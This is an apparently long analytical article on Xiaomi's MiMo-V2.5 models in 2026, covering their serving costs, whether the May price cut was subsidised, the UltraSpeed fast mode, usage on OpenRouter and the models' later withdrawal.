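The public versions do not always work the same way as Xiaomi's. SemiAnalysis describes a method in SGLang that moves only the global layers' cache to slower storage and rebuilds the short window's cache when the session resumes, while Xiaomi stores and moves both.

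Operators also have to choose good settings. SGLang's *MiMo-V2.5* guide recommends giving each sliding layer room for 30% as many tokens as a global layer on H100 and H200 processors, and 10% on the newer B200. For V2.5-Pro, these settings work out to about 2.5 and 4.4 times the capacity of a server that stores everything, respectively, compared with the roughly fivefold gain Xiaomi reports. SGLang had not yet verified the H100 and H200 setup, so an operator with long sessions may be able to give the sliding layers even less room.

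## Late May 2026: was the cut paid for by engineering or by subsidy?

At its new prices, Xiaomi probably came close to covering the cost of running V2.5-Pro for coding agents, but not the cost of developing it. Xiaomi cut its prices this far because of DeepSeek's pricing, and could afford to because of its own engineering. Xiaomi has not published the cost figures that would confirm this.

### Luo's explanation

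Luo Fuli explained the cut in a post on X, which a user copied on 28 May into Su7's thread *MiMo-V2.5 系列 API 永久降价,额度最高提升 8 倍* (2026) on the Chinese forum Stage1st. She gave one reason for the price of cached input and another for the prices of fresh input and output.

She wrote that cached input became cheaper because Xiaomi's servers could now hold five times as many tokens in their caches, which she equated with an 80% fall in caching costs. She attributed the lower prices for fresh input and output to the model's design. Only 10 of its 70 layers use global attention, so by her account reading the input takes roughly as much computation as in a 10-layer model. She said this had kept costs well below the industry average and left a "2x-3x profit margin", which Xiaomi was now passing on to developers. She added that with the servers running near full capacity, "we can still essentially break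 even" at the new prices.

The comparison with a 10-layer model holds for attention but not for prefill as a whole, because every token also passes through the experts and other weights in all 70 layers. At two operations per active parameter, those weights require about 84 billion operations per token. For a token with 100,000 others before it, attention adds about 82 billion operations with 10 global layers, and would add 573 billion if all 70 layers were global. The design therefore cuts the total by three-quarters, from 657 billion operations to about 166 billion. With 10,000 earlier tokens, it saves only about a third.

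These are still large savings, but V2.5-Pro already had this design when Xiaomi set the old prices in April. The design explains why Xiaomi had room to cut the prices of fresh input and output, but not why it did so in late May. DeepSeek's announcement on 22 May explains the timing better.

### The case that it was a subsidy

Xiaomi matched its new prices to DeepSeek's, so they are poor evidence of its own costs. The match alone doesn't show that Xiaomi sold at a loss, because it could still have made money if its costs were low enough.

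Xiaomi's accounts show it was willing to spend heavily on AI in a bad year. It reported a profit of 4.73 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, down 56.5% from a year earlier. Adjusted net profit, which excludes items such as changes in the value of investments, fell 43.1% to 6.07 billion yuan, while research and development spending rose 33.4% to 8.95 billion yuan.

| First quarter, billion yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Effect on operating profit |
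|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 25.4 | 21.8 | −3.6 |
| Research and development | 6.7 | 9.0 | −2.2 |
| Gains on investments | 2.8 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| Selling and marketing | 7.2 | 8.3 | −1.1 |
| Operating profit | 13.1 | 5.3 | −7.8 |

The rows do not add up exactly because the table leaves out smaller items. Higher research spending accounts for less than a third of the fall in operating profit, and that spending also covers cars and phones. Xiaomi blamed the lower gross profit margin on expensive components, competition in phones and its subsidies for car buyers. The quarter ended before V2.5-Pro was released, so these figures cannot show a loss from the price cut.

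Xiaomi was not short of money either. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi's First-Quarter Net Profit Halves Amid Rising Parts Cost, Fiercer Competition* reports that the company announced a share buyback of up to HK$20 billion (about $2.6 billion) alongside the results.

A loss on tokens would be small compared with Xiaomi's profit. Xiaomi says the smaller MiMo-V2.5 was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week of 20 to 26 July, with 10.5 trillion tokens. That is about a million of the 100-step coding sessions described earlier, which cost $0.15 each on V2.5. If all the use had been of that kind, Xiaomi would have earned about $160,000 in revenue that week. Even if serving the model had cost twice that, Xiaomi would have lost only about $8 million over a year at the same rate. Its adjusted profit in the second quarter was about $900 million.

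For that money, Xiaomi would get developers who know its models, adapt their software to them and report faults. In *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, Xiaomi's engineers say they want to work with more harness makers to raise cache hit rates, and those makers have more reason to cooperate if their users already run MiMo. Another reason to keep prices low, even at a loss, is Luo's argument in the post that cheap models create demand for chips, servers and power, which would make computing cheaper for everyone in the long run.

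### Luo's warning in April

Seven weeks before the cut, Luo had publicly warned AI companies against price wars. Luo was responding to Anthropic's decision, announced on 3 April, to stop customers from using their Claude subscriptions in third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), customers could still use Claude in those tools but had to pay for it separately.

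Luo responded on X two days later. Harness Guide's *Fuli Luo* (2026) summarises her argument that OpenClaw handled a single user request with several rounds of low-value tool calls, each sending more than 100,000 tokens of history. She argued that this was wasteful even when the history was cached, and that it could push other users' histories out of the cache. She thought the real cost of this use might be tens of times the subscription price. King of Computer Media's *Banned by Anthropic for consuming 10x more tokens than average users* (2026) cites an industry estimate that a $200 monthly subscription could run up $5,000 in computing costs this way, or 25 times its price.

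She called it a trap to sell tokens cheaply while letting any third-party harness use them freely. She argued that companies that did so would end up with overloaded servers and worse models, and would lose users. She thought the solution was to build more efficient harnesses and models together, rather than to make tokens cheaper.

The May cut avoids the trap she described if the new prices cover costs. Per-token billing makes the customer pay for a harness's waste, which the provider would absorb under a flat subscription. Xiaomi's revised Token Plan has a similar effect, since a harness that keeps missing the cache now uses up the customer's quota quickly.

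But the cut weakened one of the incentives she wanted. Sending 100,000 cached tokens to V2.5-Pro used to cost $0.02 and now costs $0.00036, so developers save almost nothing by keeping histories short. They still have a strong reason to avoid cache misses.

Her view of demand also seems to have changed. In April she said that the world's computing capacity could not keep up with agents' token use, and in May she welcomed low prices because they would increase use. In her May post, she explained that she had warned against cutting prices "blindly" because very few models were efficient enough to avoid a loss. That is consistent with her April remarks, but it makes her claim to break even all the more important.

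### Does the claimed margin cover the cut?

Luo made her claim about the margin when discussing fresh input and output. If she meant that the old prices were two to three times cost, the old costs per million tokens were:

| V2.5-Pro, per million tokens | Old price | Implied old cost | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.00 | $0.33 to $0.50 | $0.435 |
| Output | $3.00 | $1.00 to $1.50 | $0.87 |

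The new price of fresh input falls within the range of what it used to cost to serve. Xiaomi also reports that smaller expert groups made prefill about 40% faster. If that lowered costs in proportion, serving fresh input now costs $0.24 to $0.36 per million tokens, and Xiaomi still profits from it.

The output price is harder to justify on engineering grounds. It is 13 to 42% below the old cost, so each machine would have to generate 15 to 72% more tokens for Xiaomi to break even. The gains from routing and smaller expert groups don't help much because they apply to prefill, which runs on separate servers. Xiaomi made room for about five times as much cache during decode and fixed its multi-token prediction, but it has not published how many more tokens each machine now generates. After changes of that size, a 15% gain seems easy to reach, while a 72% gain is possible but would need better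 evidence.

Luo could also have meant that the profit was two to three times the cost, which would make the old prices three to four times the cost. In that case, producing output cost $0.75 to $1.00 before the improvements, and the new price covers most or all of that cost.

Luo's explanation fits cached input less well. Xiaomi cut the price of cached input by 98%, while Luo says the cost of caching fell by 80%, plus an unstated amount from loading caches while the processors work. If the old price had been only two to three times cost, the new price would be about a fifth of the new cost. Either Xiaomi now loses money on cached input, or its old price was much more than two to three times cost.

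### Could cached input pay for output?

A rough estimate suggests that the old margin on cached input was much larger, and that cached input may still earn money while output loses it. Take an agent step with 100,000 tokens of cached history, 875 tokens of fresh input and 214 tokens of output, and suppose that:

- each processor costs $2 an hour,
- each processor completes 400 trillion useful operations per second during prefill,
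- 16 processors handle 75 sessions at once during decode, each at 50 tokens per second,
- eight processors stand idle while the cache arrives at the best network speed Xiaomi measured.

| Per 1,000 steps | Income at the new prices | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.36 | $0.13 |
| Fresh input | $0.38 | $0.20 |
| Output | $0.19 | $0.51 |
| Total | $0.93 | $0.84 |

Under these assumptions, Xiaomi makes a small profit on the whole step but recovers little more than a third of the cost of the output. Before the cut, the cached input would have brought in $20 per thousand steps. Delivering it would have cost only about $1, even if it was seven times as expensive as now when the servers stored the full cache. Most of the 98% cut would then have come out of profit.

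The total is sensitive to uncertain assumptions. With half as many sessions at once and the same speed per session, output would cost $1.01 and the whole step would lose money. Luo's remark about running near full capacity matters because Xiaomi pays for its processors whether or not anyone is using them, so a quiet month could turn break-even into a loss.

The result also depends on how customers use the model. Someone who sends a short question and asks for a long answer pays almost entirely for output, on which the estimate shows a loss. Xiaomi would therefore do best with coding agents, which send long cached histories and generate little output.

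Paying subscribers accounted for only 30% of Xiaomi's API use in May, according to Caixin. The rest may include customers who pay by the token, but much of it was probably free. If Luo valued free tokens at list price when she said that Xiaomi could break even, the service was still losing money.

### What other hosts charged

Other companies that host the same weights have no phone or car sales to cover a loss on tokens, so their prices are an independent clue to what the model costs to run. Before the cut, two hosts listed on ModelCompare, routing-run and Crof, already charged about half as much as Xiaomi. Routing-run's version, listed as *MiMo V2.5 Pro 6bit*, has its weights compressed to six bits. WaveSpeed and Zyphra charged the same as Xiaomi.

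For the months after the cut, ModelCompare lists a price for Vultr, and Doubleword publishes its own prices, including a discount for customers who can wait up to 24 hours.

| Host | Time | Fresh input, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, old price | Until 26 May | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| WaveSpeed | May | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Crof | May | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| routing-run, six-bit | May | $0.45 | $1.35 |
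| Xiaomi, new price | From 27 May | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Vultr | August | $0.55 | $1.65 |
| Doubleword, immediate | September | $0.44 | $0.87 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | September | $0.22 | $0.44 |

Crof's prices support the lower end of Luo's claim. If Crof was not losing money, running the model cost at most half of Xiaomi's old price, even for a company without Xiaomi's own server software. Vultr charged 26% more than Xiaomi's new price for fresh input but 90% more for output, which fits the idea that output is the weak point.

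Doubleword, on the other hand, matched Xiaomi's new prices to the cent and charged half as much for work that could wait. Such work is cheaper to run because a host can do it in large batches at quiet times. If Doubleword covers its costs at $0.44, Xiaomi could plausibly cover its own at $0.87. But hosts also set prices to match competitors, and some may accept losses to win customers, so these prices don't prove what the model costs to run.

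### What would settle it

The most useful figures would be Xiaomi's costs per million tokens of cached input, fresh input and output, before and after the engineering work. They would have to include the cost of buying the processors and be reported with the processors' utilization rate.

Xiaomi's accounts are too broad to replace that figure because they combine MiMo with cars and other new businesses. That segment's gross margin fell from 20.1% in the first quarter to 19.2% in the second, which Xiaomi attributed to component prices and "the increased cost related to our AI business". If AI had caused the whole fall, MiMo would have made a gross loss of roughly 200 million yuan ($29 million) in the quarter. Its revenue was probably smaller than that loss, since the revenue line that includes MiMo grew by only about 150 million yuan, some of which came from servicing cars.

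This suggests that MiMo may have cost more to serve than it earned in the second quarter, but not that the new prices caused the shortfall. Those prices applied for only the last five weeks of the quarter, and Xiaomi gave away 100 trillion tokens in the four weeks before that. Separate accounts for MiMo would show whether MiMo as a whole was losing money, but outsiders would also need to know how much of the use was free to tell whether the price cut caused any loss.

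## June to October 2026: a faster mode, then the end of the hosted service

From 9 to 23 June 2026, Xiaomi gave selected customers access to UltraSpeed, a version of V2.5-Pro that could generate more than 1,000 tokens per second, about ten times the usual speed. Xiaomi built it with TileRT, a team that makes software for very fast inference. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes the model as running on one standard server with eight GPUs, whereas companies such as Cerebras and Groq reach similar speeds with specially designed chips.

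UltraSpeed cost three times as much as ordinary V2.5-Pro, at $2.61 per million output tokens. Developers had to apply for access, and Xiaomi gave priority to businesses and professionals. The Token Plan did not include it.

### Four-bit experts

Xiaomi stored the experts' weights in MXFP4, a format with four bits per weight instead of eight. Four bits can represent only 15 different values, from −6 to 6, so each group of 32 weights also shares a scale factor. If the factor is 1/64, a weight of 0.04 rounds to 3/64, or about 0.047.

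Such coarse rounding can damage a finished model, so Xiaomi trained its model further with the rounding applied so the weights could adapt. It also left the attention layers at higher precision. The experts hold about 1 trillion of the model's 1.02 trillion parameters, so rounding them shrinks the whole model from about a terabyte to roughly 560 GB.

### Drafting eight tokens at once

V2.5-Pro's original drafting modules predict three tokens, one after another. UltraSpeed replaces them with DFlash, a five-layer drafter that fills a block of eight positions in a single step. The main model still checks the block in one pass. The drafter attends only to the last 1,024 tokens, so its computation does not grow with the length of the text.

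Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash*, the model card for the published weights, lists the average number of tokens each pass produces. The last column shows the speed for each kind of text, assuming web code runs at 1,000 tokens per second and every pass takes equally long.

| Kind of text | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Web development | 6.30 | 1,000 |
| Mathematics problems | 5.56 | 880 |
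| Short Python functions | 4.54 | 720 |
| Repairing software | 4.29 | 680 |
| Conversation | 3.18 | 500 |

This matches the range Xiaomi gives. OraCore's *Xiaomi MiMo pushes 1T model to 1000 tokens/s* reports that Xiaomi's platform listed 500 to 1,000 tokens per second for the faster mode and 50 to 100 for ordinary V2.5-Pro. The headline speed is therefore close to the best case, and an agent repairing software would get about two-thirds of it.

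The four-bit format works well with the drafter because it reduces the data read when one pass processes several tokens. Eight tokens can use up to 64 different experts in a layer, and would use about 60 if each token's experts were selected independently. With 60 experts per layer, the processors would read about 155 GB of expert weights per pass at one byte per weight, but only 82 GB in MXFP4.

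### One program that never stops

At 1,000 tokens per second and 6.3 tokens per pass, each pass takes 6.3 milliseconds, which leaves 90 microseconds for each of the 70 layers. Ordinary serving software runs a layer as a series of separate kernels. Between kernels, the GPU must synchronise its work and often writes intermediate results to memory and reads them back. If a layer had ten kernels with a 5-microsecond gap after each, the gaps would take up 50 of the 90 microseconds.

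TileRT compiles the whole decode process into one kernel that stays on the GPU. Some groups of threads fetch the next weights while others calculate or exchange data with other GPUs. TileRT's *Two Leaps to 1000 Tokens/s on a 1T-Parameter Model* credits this change with raising speeds from dozens of tokens per second to hundreds, and attributes the rest of the increase to fitting the model and the software to each other.

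The drawback is that TileRT has to prepare the kernel for each model in advance. A new attention design can make much of that work useless.

### How many users at once?

Xiaomi did not publish the GPU model, input length or number of simultaneous requests behind its figure. The best clue is a test of TileRT on GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026). On eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second with inputs of 1,000 tokens and 340 with inputs of 8,000.

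In the tested version, each decode server handled only one request at a time. Xiaomi's record was probably also for a single user. The hardware could plausibly support it, since eight B200s can read 64 TB per second, enough to fetch the weights for one of these passes in under 2 milliseconds.

Serving one user at a time is expensive. A server writing 1,000 tokens per second would produce 3.6 million in an hour and earn $9.40 at UltraSpeed's price, while eight processors at $2 an hour each would cost $16. Customers also pay for input, but processing it requires other servers. Xiaomi called UltraSpeed's price, three times the ordinary rate, promotional. The successor's fast mode costs ten times the ordinary rate.

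Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 27 November the successor's fast mode brought in 58% of what Xiaomi earned through OpenRouter but accounted for only 0.7% of the tokens. The estimate assumes that none of the input was cached. If the fast mode had the same mix of input and output as the ordinary model, its share of earnings would be about 15%.

### Was the output as good?

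Drafting does not make the answers worse, and the new kernel carries out essentially the same calculations, so the four-bit weights are the main risk. Xiaomi compared them with the eight-bit weights on five tests:

| Test | Eight-bit | Four-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, passed three times out of three | 63.8 | 67.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.9 | 77.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 48.0 | 47.0 |
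| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 34.0 | 33.0 |

The four-bit model scored slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on three. It passed eight more tasks in Claw-Eval, if that test had its usual 199 text tasks, and repaired seven or eight fewer of the 500 programs in SWE-bench Verified. Differences this small could easily be chance, so Xiaomi's description of the model as "near-lossless" is fair for short and medium-length work. Xiaomi published no comparison on very long texts, where V2.5-Pro was already weak, and no outside group appears to have tested the two versions side by side.

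The last two rows also confirm that Xiaomi allowed tools for its launch score of 48.0 on Humanity's Last Exam.

### What ten times the speed does for an agent

Faster generation shortens only the part of a run that the model spends writing. If that part is a share $g$ of a run that takes time $T$, writing ten times as fast gives

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 - g + \frac{g}{10}\right)$$

In Xiaomi's compiler and video editor runs, the model would have spent about 19% of the time generating text if its steps were as short as a typical coding agent's, and much more if it reasoned at length.

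| Share of time spent writing | Compiler run (4.3 hours) | Video editor run (11.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 2.4 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 90% | 49 minutes | 2.2 hours |

In the first case, even infinitely fast writing would save less than a fifth of the time, because the tests, builds and file searches would take as long as before. Reading new input would also take about as long, since TileRT speeds up only decode. UltraSpeed is therefore most useful for tasks with a lot of reasoning or code between tool calls. Xiaomi demonstrated it with a Snake game written in ten seconds.

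Xiaomi also suggests using the speed to try dozens of solutions in the time one used to take. Ten times the speed allows about ten attempts of the same length, unless the server runs several at once and slows each one down. Ten attempts at triple the price would cost 30 times as much as one ordinary attempt. That could be worthwhile for an urgent problem if a program can pick out the correct answer.

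After the trial, Xiaomi announced that a commercial version was coming soon. It published the four-bit weights and the drafter, but by August nobody had released the TileRT engine for MiMo. Xiaomi's example for the published files uses SGLang on 16 processors, so people who download them are unlikely to get 1,000 tokens per second.

For other hosts, the smaller files may matter more than the speed. On eight H200s, they would leave around 500 GB for KV caches, about ten times as much as the original weights do.

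### Who used the models after the price cut

Before the cut, OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* page listed V2.5-Pro at 238 billion tokens a week. Caixin reported that the model's daily use on OpenRouter more than doubled after the announcement. Use of the smaller V2.5 rose much more, from a listed 143 billion tokens a week around the time the new prices appeared.

*小米MiMo-V2.5登顶OpenRouter全球双榜* (钟, 2026) cites a Xiaomi executive's figures for V2.5's weekly usage, which rose from 1.46 trillion tokens in May to 10.46 trillion in late July. The May figure is ten times OpenRouter's 143 billion, so the two probably cover different weeks. Usage grew sevenfold by the executive's count and more than seventyfold by OpenRouter's.

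V2.5-Pro did not reach the top five that July. In early September, OpenRouter listed ISEKAI ZERO, a role-playing app, as the model's largest identified user, at 337 billion tokens, about as many as the next four apps combined. Those four were all agents or coding tools.

Seven companies, including Xiaomi, were serving V2.5-Pro through OpenRouter by then. Their prices ranged from $0.30 to $0.52 for fresh input and from $0.61 to $1.50 for output. The cheapest was also the slowest, at 6 tokens per second, and the fastest reached 60.

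Download counts are a weaker measure of use, because a host needs to download the weights only once to serve thousands of customers. The page for the four-bit version showed no download count.

### How much of the rise was due to price?

The jump in V2.5-Pro's use right after the announcement was probably mostly due to price, since the model itself had not changed. The later growth is harder to explain. Vantage tracks the tokens that Xiaomi's own servers processed for OpenRouter, for all its models together:

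| Date in 2026 | Tokens that day | Share of all OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 0.71 trillion | 10.3% |
| 27 July | 1.71 trillion | 19.4% |
| 29 July | 0.78 trillion | 9.5% |
| 16 August | 0.61 trillion | 5.9% |
| 17 August | 1.91 trillion | 14.3% |
| 29 August | 0.55 trillion | 4.2% |
| 5 September | 0.14 trillion | 0.9% |
| 8 September | 1.41 trillion | 7.4% |
| 13 October | 1.93 trillion | 7.3% |
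| 29 October | 0.40 trillion | 1.2% |
| 27 November | 0.35 trillion | 0.9% |

Xiaomi's standard prices stayed the same throughout, so they cannot have caused its traffic to repeatedly triple or fall by more than half within days. Rivals' prices may have caused some of those swings. DeepSeek's price increase took effect late on 16 August, and Xiaomi's traffic tripled the next day, which looks like customers moving to the cheaper service. But most of the gain had gone by 29 August, although DeepSeek's higher prices remained.

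A rival's pricing also helped V2.5 take first place in late July. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型使用熱度稱冠全球 小米MiMo-V2.5最受青睞* reports that Tencent's Hy3, which had led for two weeks, lost 85% of its traffic when its free version left OpenRouter. The free version had been handling about 11.7 trillion tokens a week. If it had stayed at that level, V2.5 would have come second.

High use did not depend on the May prices, since ZDNet Korea's *샤오미 AI 모델, 개발자 커뮤니티서 호출량 1위* reported V2-Pro at the top of OpenRouter's weekly ranking in March, two months before the cut. The whole market was also growing quickly. Vantage's market-share figures imply that OpenRouter's daily total rose from about 7 trillion tokens at the start of July to 39 trillion in late November.

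Low prices probably made V2.5 a candidate for routine work at many companies, but they didn't make customers stay. An OpenRouter user can switch models by changing one line of configuration, and several competitors were almost as cheap. The share of the growth due to the price cut can't be reliably estimated, because no comparable model kept its old price.

### A price that outlived the model

Xiaomi gave customers 12 days' notice that it would withdraw the V2.5 models on 21 October, according to IT之家's *小米发布 MiMo-V2.5-Pro 模型下线通知，可替换为 V2.6 版本* (2026). In the week before the withdrawal, it sent their requests to the V2.6 successors.

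Xiaomi had described the May prices as permanent, but its own service offered V2.5-Pro at those prices for only 147 days. Xiaomi charged the same prices for the successors, but stopped hosting the model customers were using when it made the promise. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept the V4-Pro name but raised the price, and customers of both companies had little protection beyond the provider's word.

A customer's bill could change even at the same price per token, because a new model may produce more tokens. IT之家 notes that V2.6-Flash, which replaced the smaller V2.5, allows up to 131,072 output tokens by default, four times the old limit. Customers' sampling settings also have no effect on the new models when reasoning is on. A developer who missed the notice would have received answers from a different model under the old name for a week, possibly without realising it.

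### What open weights preserved

Developers who wanted to keep using V2.5-Pro could move to another host. About a week after Xiaomi withdrew it, OpenRouter still offered it at $0.30 for fresh input and $0.61 for output, 30% below Xiaomi's old prices. Customers were using about 37 billion tokens there, apparently per week, compared with 238 billion before the price cut. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Non-reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, updated after V2.6 came out, lists GMI, DeepInfra and Zyphra as hosts.

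V2-Pro's users had no such choice when Xiaomi retired that model in June, because Xiaomi had never released its weights and no other company could host it. This matters most to people who need the same model over time, such as researchers repeating an experiment or a company that has tested its software with one version.

Running V2.5-Pro privately costs much more than using a host. Eight H200s at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,700 a month. At Xiaomi's May prices, the same money would buy nearly 28,000 of the 100-step coding sessions described earlier.

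Other hosts can also stop offering an open model when too few people use it. Xiaomi released V2-Flash's weights under the same license, yet by late October OpenRouter listed no price for the model. Its remaining users had to find another host or run the weights themselves.
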